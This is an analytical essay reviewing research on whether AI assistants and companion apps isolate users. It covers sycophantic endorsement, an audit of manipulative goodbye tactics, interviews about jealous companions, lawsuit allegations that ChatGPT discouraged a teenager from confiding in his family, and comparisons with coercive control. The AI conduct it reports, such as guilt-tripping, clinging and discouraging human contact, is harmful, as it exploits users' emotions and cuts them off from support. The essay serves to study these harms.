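The therapist replies were the most comforting, and they endorsed the least. A developer can therefore reduce endorsement without making the assistant less kind. But ordinary users may not reward this change. Chi and colleagues showed some of the replies to 94 US adults, who rated the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful. Of the instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified, only 60% were caught by a majority of the lay raters. Even the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, though, and the lay raters were judging replies to strangers. The researchers looked only at first replies, not long conversations, and did not measure how the replies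 affected anyone.

Separating comfort from endorsement should help the sister, since the woman would no longer hear every night that she is right. It is less clear that this would help the friend. In the three-week trial, the assistant's growing appeal seemed to come from people feeling understood rather than more certain. The neutral version lacked both validating language and agreement, so the trial can't show which of the two made the difference. A warm assistant that never took sides might compete with friends as well as a flattering one, or better. Researchers could test this by varying comfort and endorsement separately and seeing which one changes whom people turn to with their next problem.

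### People who would otherwise tell no one

Many users have no confidant for an AI to displace, or have something they can't bring themselves to tell anyone. For them, a listener that doesn't judge is a clear gain. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man who had lost his father said he opened up more to ChatGPT because he didn't feel like a burden. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which 25 minutes of emotional disclosure helped people whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI.

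I see no good reason to doubt such cases.

It is hard to know how often people confide in a chatbot instead of another person. A YouGov poll reported in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) found that 13% of US adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had not told any human. Without the chatbot, they might have told nobody, or they might just as easily have told a friend.

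Suppose that 100 people each have a problem, and that without chatbots 60 would tell someone and 40 would tell no one.

| | Tell a person | Tell only a chatbot | Tell no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Chatbot brings first disclosures | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Chatbot replaces disclosures to people | 35 | 25 | 40 |

Suppose a poll of 100 people, taken after chatbots arrived, finds that 25 have told only a chatbot about a problem. Those 25 might otherwise have told no one, in which case they have gained a listener, or they might each have told a friend or relative, who now never hears about it. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

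The experiment in which people named their usual confidant can't settle this either, because everyone in it had somebody to name. A better test would recruit people with a problem they haven't told anyone about and ask whom, if anyone, they expect to tell. The researchers would then give a random half a chatbot to discuss it with and ask everyone a month later whom they had told. If people mostly tell the chatbot things they would otherwise have told no one, the two groups should tell other people about equally often, and the extra disclosures should come from those who had expected to tell no one. If the chatbot replaces friends, fewer people in the chatbot group should have told the person they had in mind.

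The month's delay matters because telling a chatbot first can also make it easier to tell a person later. In the same poll, 23% of adults under 30 said they had confided in a chatbot before telling a person, and some of them may have been rehearsing. Ashleigh Golden, a clinical psychologist quoted in The Next Web, thinks a chatbot can help someone turn a messy feeling into something they can discuss with their partner. A study that ended after a day would count that person as having replaced their partner with a chatbot, even if they talked to their partner later.

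## What chatbots say when users try to leave or turn to others

Goodbyes are a good place to look for the effects of an engagement incentive, because the user has just said they are about to end the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, about 12% to 23% contained a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say they are leaving.

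### Six answers to a goodbye

The researchers then tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion, GPT-4o sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, each time with a companion that had no history with the user. Two of the researchers sorted the 1,200 replies by hand and found six tactics. A companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, claim to be hurt, press for an answer, ignore the goodbye, or describe physically holding the user back.

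At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None appeared on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and the companion replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

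| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to be hurt or to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Holds the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
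| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

The 14-fold increase in the paper's abstract comes from the hint. People who got it sent another 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The ratio is large, but the extra chat amounted to only about 17 words and a minute and a half. The comparison also favors the hint, because "I want to say one more thing" invites a reply, unlike "Goodbye and take care." Also, these people had not decided to leave; the study's time limit had ended the chat. Of those who wrote back after one of the five tactics, 75% repeated that they were going.

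Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, while enjoyment did not explain staying after any of the tactics. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic but none of the extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick retort and left. Among those who wrote back, a third reacted negatively when the companion "grabbed" their arm, and a fifth did when it said it existed solely for them. These two tactics also increased people's desire to quit the most.

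This limits the incentive. Suppose the reward counts messages and clinging makes every session 10% longer, raising its value from 1 to 1.1. With the earlier discount factor of 0.95 and return probability of 0.9, the gain disappears if clinging lowers the return probability to about 0.885. A developer that counted only the current session's messages would favor all five tactics, but would probably drop the ones that make people angry if it looked months ahead. So a companion that begs its user to stay seems more likely to result from a short horizon than a long one.

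Chatbots could keep using the hint whether users miss the manipulation or notice it and stay anyway. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas argues that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest something slightly different, because participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them want to quit. The neutral goodbye was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", though, and the hint might have looked worse beside a warm one.

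### Needy and jealous companions

Four pairs of messages are little evidence of how a companion behaves after someone has talked to it for a year. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps, while others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

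Several companions claimed to need the user. One kept asking a woman whether she really loved it and rejected her answer when she swore that she did. When a man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he got busy or his life improved. That reply closely matches what the return-visit model predicts, but a single reply can't show that any reward produced it.

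Chen and Hiniker report that some companions presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user, and claimed that family or friends would not understand or did not deserve the user's openness. Their example is milder. When a woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A good friend might say the same, but would be less likely to promise, as the companion then did, to stay by her side even if nobody else understood her.

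Another woman's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend" when chatting with it. When she traveled to see him, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else and saying "I could be better". In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to break up with it.

Not every companion discouraged human contact. When a Replika user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, and added, "But until then, you always have me." A count of replies that refer users to other people would include this one, even though half of it encouraged her to stay.

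The study can't show how common this behavior is because it had only sixteen volunteers, a few of whom had posted publicly about their companions, and all of them chose which chats to share. Chen and Hiniker liken some of the behavior to abusive relationships. They also write that these systems are "designed to" hold on to users, but they studied what the companions wrote, not how the companies built the systems.

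### Allegations in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes his chats at length. Lawyers wrote it to win a case, so it quotes the chats selectively, and its account of OpenAI's motives is an allegation.

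In one exchange, Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything, including his darkest thoughts, and was still there and still his friend. Adam had just named a person he trusted, so ChatGPT could easily have suggested that he talk to his brother. Instead, it compared how much Adam had told each of them, which was bound to favor ChatGPT.

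The complaint also alleges that after Adam had a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise", for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave the evidence out. It offered to help him think about who might be safest to talk to, or to keep things "just here, just us".

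Yet the same complaint says that each time Adam said he was about to kill himself, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT both encouraged him to seek help and discouraged him from turning to others within a few months. Shi and colleagues cite the exchange about his brother to argue against using engagement metrics for emotional conversations, though the exchange doesn't show what OpenAI rewarded.

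The courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raine case among them. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. In April, a federal judge let a suit continue over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*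 reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the family had already sued in state court, a ruling that has no bearing on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits cite sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to build dependency. But the suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and most of their examples involve physical harm.

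### Measuring referral and discouragement

Interviews and complaints don't establish how often chatbots say such things, and for general assistants the frequency matters more than the worst example. OpenAI has said that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis hotlines, but acknowledged that some safeguards might not activate during longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). That statement concerns emergencies, so it leaves open whether ChatGPT also becomes less likely, as a conversation gets longer, to suggest that a lonely user call a friend.

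Counting the conversations that contain a referral would be misleading. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of making a referral in each reply of a short conversation, but only a 2% chance in each reply of a long one. A conversation of 10 replies then has a 40% chance of containing at least one referral, and a conversation of 100 replies has an 87% chance. The assistant would seem to refer people more in long conversations, even though its referral rate per reply had fallen by more than half.

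A better measure would count referrals per opportunity. Researchers could write a message in which the user mentions a trusted brother, insert it after 5, 50 and 300 exchanges, and record whether the assistant suggests talking to him, says nothing about it, or disparages him. If an assistant disparaged him in one conversation in a thousand, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, that rate would still affect many people.

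### Scripts, fiction and training

A companion chatbot may beg its user to stay because the company wrote neediness into the model's instructions or built it into the surrounding app. The model may also be imitating the jealous lovers and tearful partings common in novels and role-play. Or it may have learned the behavior because training or selection on users' responses favored replies that kept people talking. Only this last explanation directly supports the claim that rewards produce the behavior. But a company is responding to the same incentive if it notices that scripted or imitated neediness raises engagement and keeps it for that reason.

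De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. They reasonably take Flourish's clean record as evidence that a company's intentions matter, but Flourish also differs from PolyBuzz and Talkie in offering a single wellness companion instead of a cast of characters. On those two apps and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. These characters may be popular because they are dramatic, in which case users selected for the drama. Fiction would naturally explain a reply that narrates grabbing someone's arm. It also fits the companion that threatened suicide, because its creator had based it on a character with a mental illness from a book the woman didn't know.

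Product design must account for some of what Chen and Hiniker found, because a model can't send phone notifications unless the company has built a way to do it. One woman's AI companion picked quarrels that used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to make up with him. The company set the message limit, but the quarrels could have come from a script, from romance novels or from training.

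The evidence for learned behavior is weaker. Chai's developers had published a method for choosing replies that keep users writing, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. If choosing replies this way were the main cause, we would expect Chai's rate to be high. The comparison is rough, because the method dates from 2023 and Chai may have changed its system before the audit.

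The exchange about Adam Raine's brother doesn't fit role-play well, since the complaint presents it as an ordinary conversation with no character or story. The complaint blames OpenAI, alleging that from May 2024 the company instructed ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed suicide. Such a rule could be reasonable, since a crisis counselor wouldn't hang up either. The rule might explain why ChatGPT kept talking, but not why it compared itself favorably with Raine's brother. Learned agreeableness could explain the comparison, as could imitation of how confidants talk in books.

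Experiments could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time while keeping the goodbyes the same. If the clinging stops when researchers remove the company's instructions, those instructions caused it. If it stops when they change the character from a lover to a librarian, it probably came from role-play. If it is more common after the model is trained on user responses than before, with the same instructions and character, the training caused it. Outsiders can already change the character on many apps, but they generally need the company's help to remove hidden instructions or run an earlier version of the model.

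## The comparison with coercive control and high-demand groups

A woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her AI companion that she was putting on a dress for a party, and it told her to change because the dress would attract looks. Many people would recognize this as a sign of control if a boyfriend had said it. Research on abusive partners and cults describes how one party cuts another off from friends and family. Some of this research applies to chatbots, but an assistant lacks most of the means abusers use.

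### Coercive control

The sociologist Evan Stark developed the idea of coercive control largely from his work as a forensic expert in cases involving abused women. *Coercive Control* (Stark, 2010) describes a continuing pattern in which one partner, usually a man, dominates the other through violence, intimidation, isolation and control. Police and courts tended to judge each assault separately, by the injury it caused. Stark argued that this misses most of the harm, because over 90% of the assaults cause no injury and most victims who seek help also face nonviolent tactics. Some of his clients had to answer the phone by the third ring or write down every penny they spent, always under an implied threat.

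Stark uses "isolation" to mean restricting a victim's access to friends, relatives, coworkers and professionals who could help. A woman who no longer sees her sister loses someone who could comfort her after a bad night, tell her that her husband's rules are strange, or give her a room if she leaves.

*Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) distinguishes coercion from control. Coercion is the use of force or threats to get a particular response, while control works indirectly by depriving, exploiting and commanding people. Control can do harm without violence. In a Finnish survey cited in the paper, older women whose partners had not assaulted them for an average of ten years reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners were still assaulting them.

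### High-demand groups

High-demand groups, often called cults, expect nearly total commitment from their members. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had undergone political indoctrination in China, and in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* he proposed criteria for judging any environment. The most basic is milieu control, the control of human communication. Janja Lalich's *Thought-Reform System* (2024), a summary of Lifton's criteria, explains that this includes people's communication with themselves. Members stop arguing with themselves about what is true, and so spend no time on doubts.

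Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, built on this work with the BITE model, which covers control of behavior, information, thought and emotion. The checklist in Hassan's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2023) includes threats to harm former members and their families. According to the Freedom of Mind Resource Center's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control Handout* (2024), groups introduce recruits to the system "one small step at a time".

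Scholars disagree about how far to trust such accounts. A journalist first used the word "brainwashing" to describe how the Chinese government seemed to make people cooperate during the Korean War. The encyclopedia entry *Steven Hassan* notes that some sociologists of religion criticize Hassan for applying theories of mind control to what they prefer to call new religious movements. Critics commonly object that the idea of brainwashing treats members as if they had never really chosen their religion.

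The evidence for BITE is also thin. Hassan studied his own model in his doctoral dissertation. Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022) reports that BITE's four components reduced statistically to nearly one factor, authoritarian control. This suggests that people who report one kind of control tend to report the others too. It does not show that the model measures four separate things, or that a high score can distinguish a controlling group from a merely strict one. Coercive control has a larger research base, but *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* found that studies measured it with many different scales. None of these results would validate a "control score" for chatbots.

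### How isolation works

Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister has a husband who wants her to see less of her family. He starts by casting doubt on the sister, saying she only rings when she wants something. Then he asks his wife to keep their money troubles secret. The sister now knows less about his wife's life, so her advice gets worse, and he can point out that she doesn't understand. He plans something for every Sunday, when the sisters used to meet, and if his wife goes to her sister's anyway, he sulks for two days. After six months, his wife would have to explain her long silence, so going back is awkward even when he doesn't object.

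Men abused by their partners describe much the same process in *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland*. Their partners tried to "poison" the men's relationships with relatives and friends, controlled whom the men contacted, and harassed people to drive them away. The men lost people who might have helped them escape, which reinforced the idea that they could trust only their partner.

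A partner can isolate someone without forbidding anything. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) gives examples of how a user might mention such a partner to a chatbot, at three levels of severity. In the mildest, he isn't keen on her going out without him. In the next, it is "easier not to make plans with friends, he sulks". In the most severe, she has mostly stopped seeing her friends to keep the peace.

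Isolation also affects what a person believes, because it removes people who might contradict a false claim. Suppose the husband says something false about the sister, and anyone his wife mentions it to has a 40% chance of objecting. If she confides in four people, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them objects. With one confidant the chance is 40%, and with none it is zero, even though his claim is no more convincing than before.

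### What carries over to an assistant

The same arithmetic applies if the woman has let four friendships lapse because she talks everything over with an assistant, even if it never criticized anyone. But a husband or a sect would replace her friends' opinions with their own, whereas a sycophantic assistant would mostly repeat hers back to her. She is therefore more likely to become surer that her sister was selfish than to end up following a leader.

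Milieu control, in which a group controls all of its members' communication, also has a rough parallel. Someone who takes every worry to an assistant and feels better within a minute may spend less time thinking their worries through alone. This is much weaker than milieu control, because the user can still read, argue and phone anyone they like.

When an abuser tells his partner that nobody else understands her, the claim is often false, at least at first. The same claim from an AI assistant could become partly true, because a user who tells it things for six months that she tells no one else gives it information her friends lack. She could change that by talking to her friends, but the claim gives her a reason not to.

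Leaving becomes harder in both cases, mostly for different reasons. The UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023) explains that victims may stay because of housing, money, children or a lack of other support. A person who gives up an assistant loses its familiar manner and its memory of their conversations. The two cases share only the lack of other support, which an assistant could help prevent by making referrals while the user still has someone to turn to.

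### What does not carry over

Fear is the largest difference between coercive control and dependence on an assistant. *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse* cites Judith Herman's observation that abused partners and hostages both experience "terror, intermittent reward, isolation, and enforced dependency". An assistant might contribute to isolation and dependency, but it can't hit anyone or take their children. Even the AI companion that threatened suicide relied on its user's concern for it rather than fear for her own safety.

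Researchers therefore can't apply estimates of harm from studies of coercive control to AI assistants. Stark and Hester describe a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence. These harms require a man who can follow a woman after she leaves, and a user who deletes an app faces no such danger.

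If a user isn't afraid of the assistant, they must stay because of comfort, habit or a lack of alternatives. Users also need a different kind of help than victims of coercive control do. A woman who is afraid of her husband needs protection, while Tom, who has stopped ringing his brother, mainly needs a reason to call him.

An AI assistant also doesn't control its user's money or movement. Stark objected to the term "psychological abuse" because a woman without money or transport is dependent however she feels about it. The user of an assistant still has her income, her transport and a way to reach her family, and her dependence is mostly emotional. Her situation therefore lacks much of what Stark meant by "coercive control."

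An assistant with a long memory may have more information about a woman than a jealous husband who reads her texts. The husband uses what he learns to catch and punish her, while the assistant uses its memory to tailor its replies to her. The main risk from the assistant is therefore persuasion. For example, it might bring up an old grievance whenever she mentions visiting her sister.

Intent matters less to this comparison than it seems to. The UK guidance describes coercive control as "an intentional pattern of behaviour", but the offense in England and Wales also covers people who ought to have known that their repeated conduct would have a serious effect. The test is what a reasonable person with the same information would have known. One could morally hold a company with millions of chat logs to that standard, but the law itself applies only to partners, former partners and relatives.

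People can also arrive at effective tactics without a plan. According to *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, abusers develop tactics by trial and error, using their intimate knowledge of the victim. Training on users' responses also works by trial and error. But an abuser who wants control will look for a new tactic when someone blocks the old one, while a model will learn new tactics only if its training still rewards them. Changing the reward should therefore work better than banning particular phrases.

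Stark and Hester review research on divorcing mothers that offers a closer parallel. The most common pattern of control was "constraint through commitment", in which partners restricted each other or themselves to keep the marriage going. A minority of situations involved "constraint through force", in which husbands deprived their wives of freedom. Tom, who stays in with the assistant because he finds it pleasant and his brother difficult, is mostly restricting himself.

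### Warning signs

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) applies ideas about coercive control more directly to AI, turning them into labels for a model's replies, such as isolation, secrecy, surveillance and dependency. The paper uses the labels to mark whether a reply assists manipulative tactics, not to diagnose users or relationships. Similar signs could help someone reading a transcript, or a friend who is worried about a user, as long as they also consider innocent explanations.

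| Sign | More worrying | Often innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of someone close to the user | The assistant repeats it after hearing one side | The user has described violence by that person |
| Secrecy | The assistant urges the user to hide their conversations from a trusted friend | The assistant helps a user hide an escape plan from an abuser |
| Exclusive understanding | The assistant compares itself favorably with the user's brother | The user says that the assistant understands them |
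| Cost of going out | The assistant acts hurt when the user has plans | The assistant asks afterwards how the evening went |
| Change in the user's life | Conversations fill the time the user once spent with friends | The user has a new baby or has moved away |

A single warning sign is weak evidence that an assistant is isolating its user. Suppose 1 in 100 assistants has an isolating effect, and that these assistants disparage a user's friend in 20% of conversations, while other assistants do so in 2%. If a reader sees one conversation and it contains such a remark, the chance that the assistant is an isolating one is about 9%. If the reader sees ten conversations and three contain such remarks, the chance is about 71%, but if only one does, it is under 2%. These figures are invented, and real conversations with the same user are not independent, but the example shows why a reader also needs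 to count the conversations without a remark.

Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend that companies respond to recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated signals. In the companion chats they studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained behavior related to overreliance, so someone who read a few messages at random could easily miss a pattern or mistake a single remark for a pattern.

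### Where the comparison misleads

People who have learned to look for grooming, in which someone gradually wins another person's trust to exploit them, may see it in any warm exchange. Private disclosures, regular contact and patient attention are also part of therapy and friendship. Even Ruth, who uses her assistant to rehearse talks with her manager, would show several of the signs that make people worry about Tom.

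It would also be a mistake to treat users as captives, since most adults who use an assistant can stop without being punished and may have good reasons to continue. Even people under real coercion are not passive, and *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* stresses that victims always resist. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on companion systems that use coercion and control to keep users engaged, but they don't treat attachment to an AI as harmful in itself.

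Stark's work gives grounds for rejecting the comparison. He tied men's coercive control of women to sexual inequality, and thought researchers knew too little to describe its extent or consequences in LGBT relationships. Hester and Catherine Donovan were more willing to extend the idea, after their survey of 746 LGBT people in Britain found coercive control in same-sex relationships too. But those partners could still threaten and hurt each other, so extending the idea to software is a much larger step.

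For some people, an assistant may be a way out of isolation. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) reports that survivors of coercive control now take their situations to chatbots. In the paper's hypothetical example, a woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times asks an assistant to write him the letter he expects, apologizing for having refused and promising to keep her location on. If the assistant simply writes the letter, it helps him control her, even though it has never tried to isolate her itself. It could instead ask whether she feels safe and whether there is someone she trusts. A developer that treated every private, intense conversation as a sign of dependence might cut her off from the only place where she had mentioned her partner's demands.

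## The internet paradox and the displacement hypothesis

An assistant could reduce the time users spend with friends by filling the evenings when they would have met, even if it never turned them against each other. Researchers had the same worry about the internet when it first reached people's homes, and an early study seemed to confirm it. A few years later, the same team found that most of the harm had faded.

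### The first families online

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to families in eight Pittsburgh neighborhoods. Software recorded people's hours online, their email and the websites they visited. Participants completed surveys before they started and again in May 1997. The surveys covered how much they talked with their families, how many people they kept up with nearby and farther away, and their stress, loneliness and symptoms of depression.

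*Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people from 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles, feel lonelier and report more symptoms of depression. The effects were small. Kraut and colleagues called them a paradox because people had used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does them good.

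Everyone in the study had internet access, so it compared heavier users with lighter users rather than with non-users. The families started with unusually strong social ties, and few of their friends and relatives were online. Spending an evening on the internet in 1995 could therefore easily take them away from the people they knew best, even if they spent it writing to someone.

*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) followed 208 members of the original families until February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), a chapter adapted from that paper, compared the follow-up results with the earlier ones.

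| Outcome | Effect of more use in the first 12 to 18 months | Effect of more use over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Communication within the family | Fell | No overall effect |
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Symptoms of depression | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
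| Stress | Rose | Rose |

Only the link between internet use and stress lasted. Robert Kraut guessed in Carnegie Mellon News (2001) that, for users, the internet had become "just another thing on their to-do list".

The other effects may have faded because people learned to use the internet better, or because the internet itself improved. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled, so the families could reach many more of their friends online. Instant messaging also became widely available. A study that follows the same people can't separate these explanations, because they gained experience while the internet was changing. Whatever the cause, a survey that stopped in 1997 would have misled readers about the longer term. This is a reason for caution about chatbot trials that last three or four weeks, whatever they find.

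### A second sample and a failed experiment

The team also recruited more than 400 people from Pittsburgh-area households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and surveyed them three times between February 1998 and February 1999. The study was meant to include an experiment, in which the researchers offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225, about what the service was worth.

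Within six months, 84% of the households that got the money had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those that got the free service. The ten-point gap would have made even a large effect hard to detect. If going online reduced a household's time with other people by ten hours a month, the two groups would have differed by about one hour. The researchers abandoned the experimental comparison, combined the groups and compared people by how much they said they used the internet. Anyone who tries to keep a comparison group away from chatbots for a year may now have the same problem.

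This time, most of the results were good. People who used the internet more had larger increases in their social circles, saw more of their friends and family face to face, and felt more trust in others. But their stress also rose slightly, they came to know less about Pittsburgh, and they were less keen to stay there. These findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would have provided. People's reports of their own use also matched the automatic records only moderately (a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match).

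As more people went online, watching television was, on the whole, the only thing they did less of at home. That may explain much of the difference from the first study. An hour online does not harm friendships if it replaces an hour of television, and it may help them if the person spends it arranging to meet somebody.

### Displacement as a time budget

According to the displacement hypothesis, people use a new technology during time they would otherwise have spent with other people. If h is the number of hours someone uses it and s is the share of each hour that comes out of time with people, then:

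lost contact = s × h

Ruth, who rehearses difficult conversations with her assistant, and Tom, who has stopped ringing his brother, might each use an assistant for three and a half hours a week. If Ruth mostly gives up television for it, her s might be 0.1, and she would lose about 21 minutes of company a week. If Tom mostly gives up phone calls and evenings out, his s might be 0.6, and he would lose about two hours and six minutes. Even if Ruth doubled her use, she would lose only a third as much company as Tom.

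A company's logs would show the same h for both of them. To estimate s, a researcher has to know what they would otherwise have done with the time, which the logs don't record. The value of s can even be negative. If rehearsing with the assistant gives Ruth the confidence to have lunch with her colleagues, using it increases her time with other people.

Estimates of s for the internet vary widely. Researchers at Stanford University found that an hour online was associated with 23.5 fewer minutes of face-to-face contact with friends, coworkers and family, according to The New York Times' *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing*. That makes s about 0.39. The hour was also associated with ten fewer minutes of television and 8.5 fewer minutes of sleep. The researchers surveyed 4,839 Americans in June 2004, and the average internet user spent three hours a day online, according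 to ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*. At 23.5 minutes an hour, that would mean about 70 fewer minutes of face-to-face contact a day.

American time diaries from 2003 to 2011 point to a much smaller loss. Each extra minute of leisure online was associated with only about 0.05 fewer minutes of socializing offline, and with a reduction roughly three times as large in time spent on television and video. At that rate, three hours online would mean nine fewer minutes of socializing offline. The estimates may differ partly because the Stanford figure includes contact with coworkers, while the later one covers only leisure.

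The value of s also depends on when people go online. *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008) found that weekend internet use was more strongly related to less time with friends and family than weekday use was. This makes sense because most friends are at work on a weekday morning. Similarly, s may be close to zero when someone uses an assistant at three in the morning, because friends are usually asleep, although the lost sleep could itself be harmful.

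### When quiet people go online more

Comparing different people at one time can produce a large estimate of s even when the technology displaces nothing. Suppose sociable people spend 15 hours a week with others and 4 online, while quiet people spend 12 hours with others and 10 online, and neither group saw any less of other people after getting the internet. A researcher who surveyed them once would find that the quiet people spent six more hours online and three fewer with others, and might conclude that s was 0.5. The true value is zero, because the quiet people already spent less time with others before they got the internet.

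The best way to test the displacement hypothesis is to follow the same people before and after they start using the web. *Web-use and Net-nerds* did this with time diaries that a nationally representative group kept more than once, and found that the web's apparent harm to sociability disappeared. People who began using the web spent more time on outings such as going to the cinema or eating in restaurants.

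Following people over time doesn't rule out every confounder. Someone whose marriage ends may see fewer friends and spend more time online in the same month, and the diaries would show both changes but not whether either caused the other. This could easily happen with chatbots too, because people often confide in them when something has gone wrong. Only an experiment that randomly assigns who uses the technology properly addresses this problem.

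### Stimulation, the rich and the lonely

The main rival to the displacement hypothesis is the stimulation hypothesis, that online contact leads to more or better offline contact. Valkenburg and Peter (2007) tested the two against each other in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, using a survey of 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds. Under both hypotheses, going online affects well-being by changing how much time teenagers spend with their existing friends, which in turn affects the quality of those friendships. The hypotheses differ on whether online communication increases or reduces that time.

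The survey supported the stimulation hypothesis. Teenagers who used instant messaging more also spent more time with their friends in person, those who spent more time with friends had better friendships, and those with better friendships were more satisfied with life. Public chatrooms, where teenagers more often talked to strangers, had no such effect on well-being. Of those surveyed, 91% said they often or always used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, compared with 37% for chatrooms.

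Even if every link were causal, though, the benefit would be tiny. The correlations along the chain are 0.16, 0.30 and 0.20, and their product is about 0.01. A teenager who spent an extra 21 hours a week on instant messaging would be about a hundredth of a standard deviation more satisfied with life. The survey also took place only once, so it has the same weakness as the early evidence for displacement. Sociable teenagers may simply message their friends more and also see them more.

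Still, the results fit a wider pattern. *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2009) notes that several 1990s studies suggested the internet did harm, while later ones tended to find the opposite.

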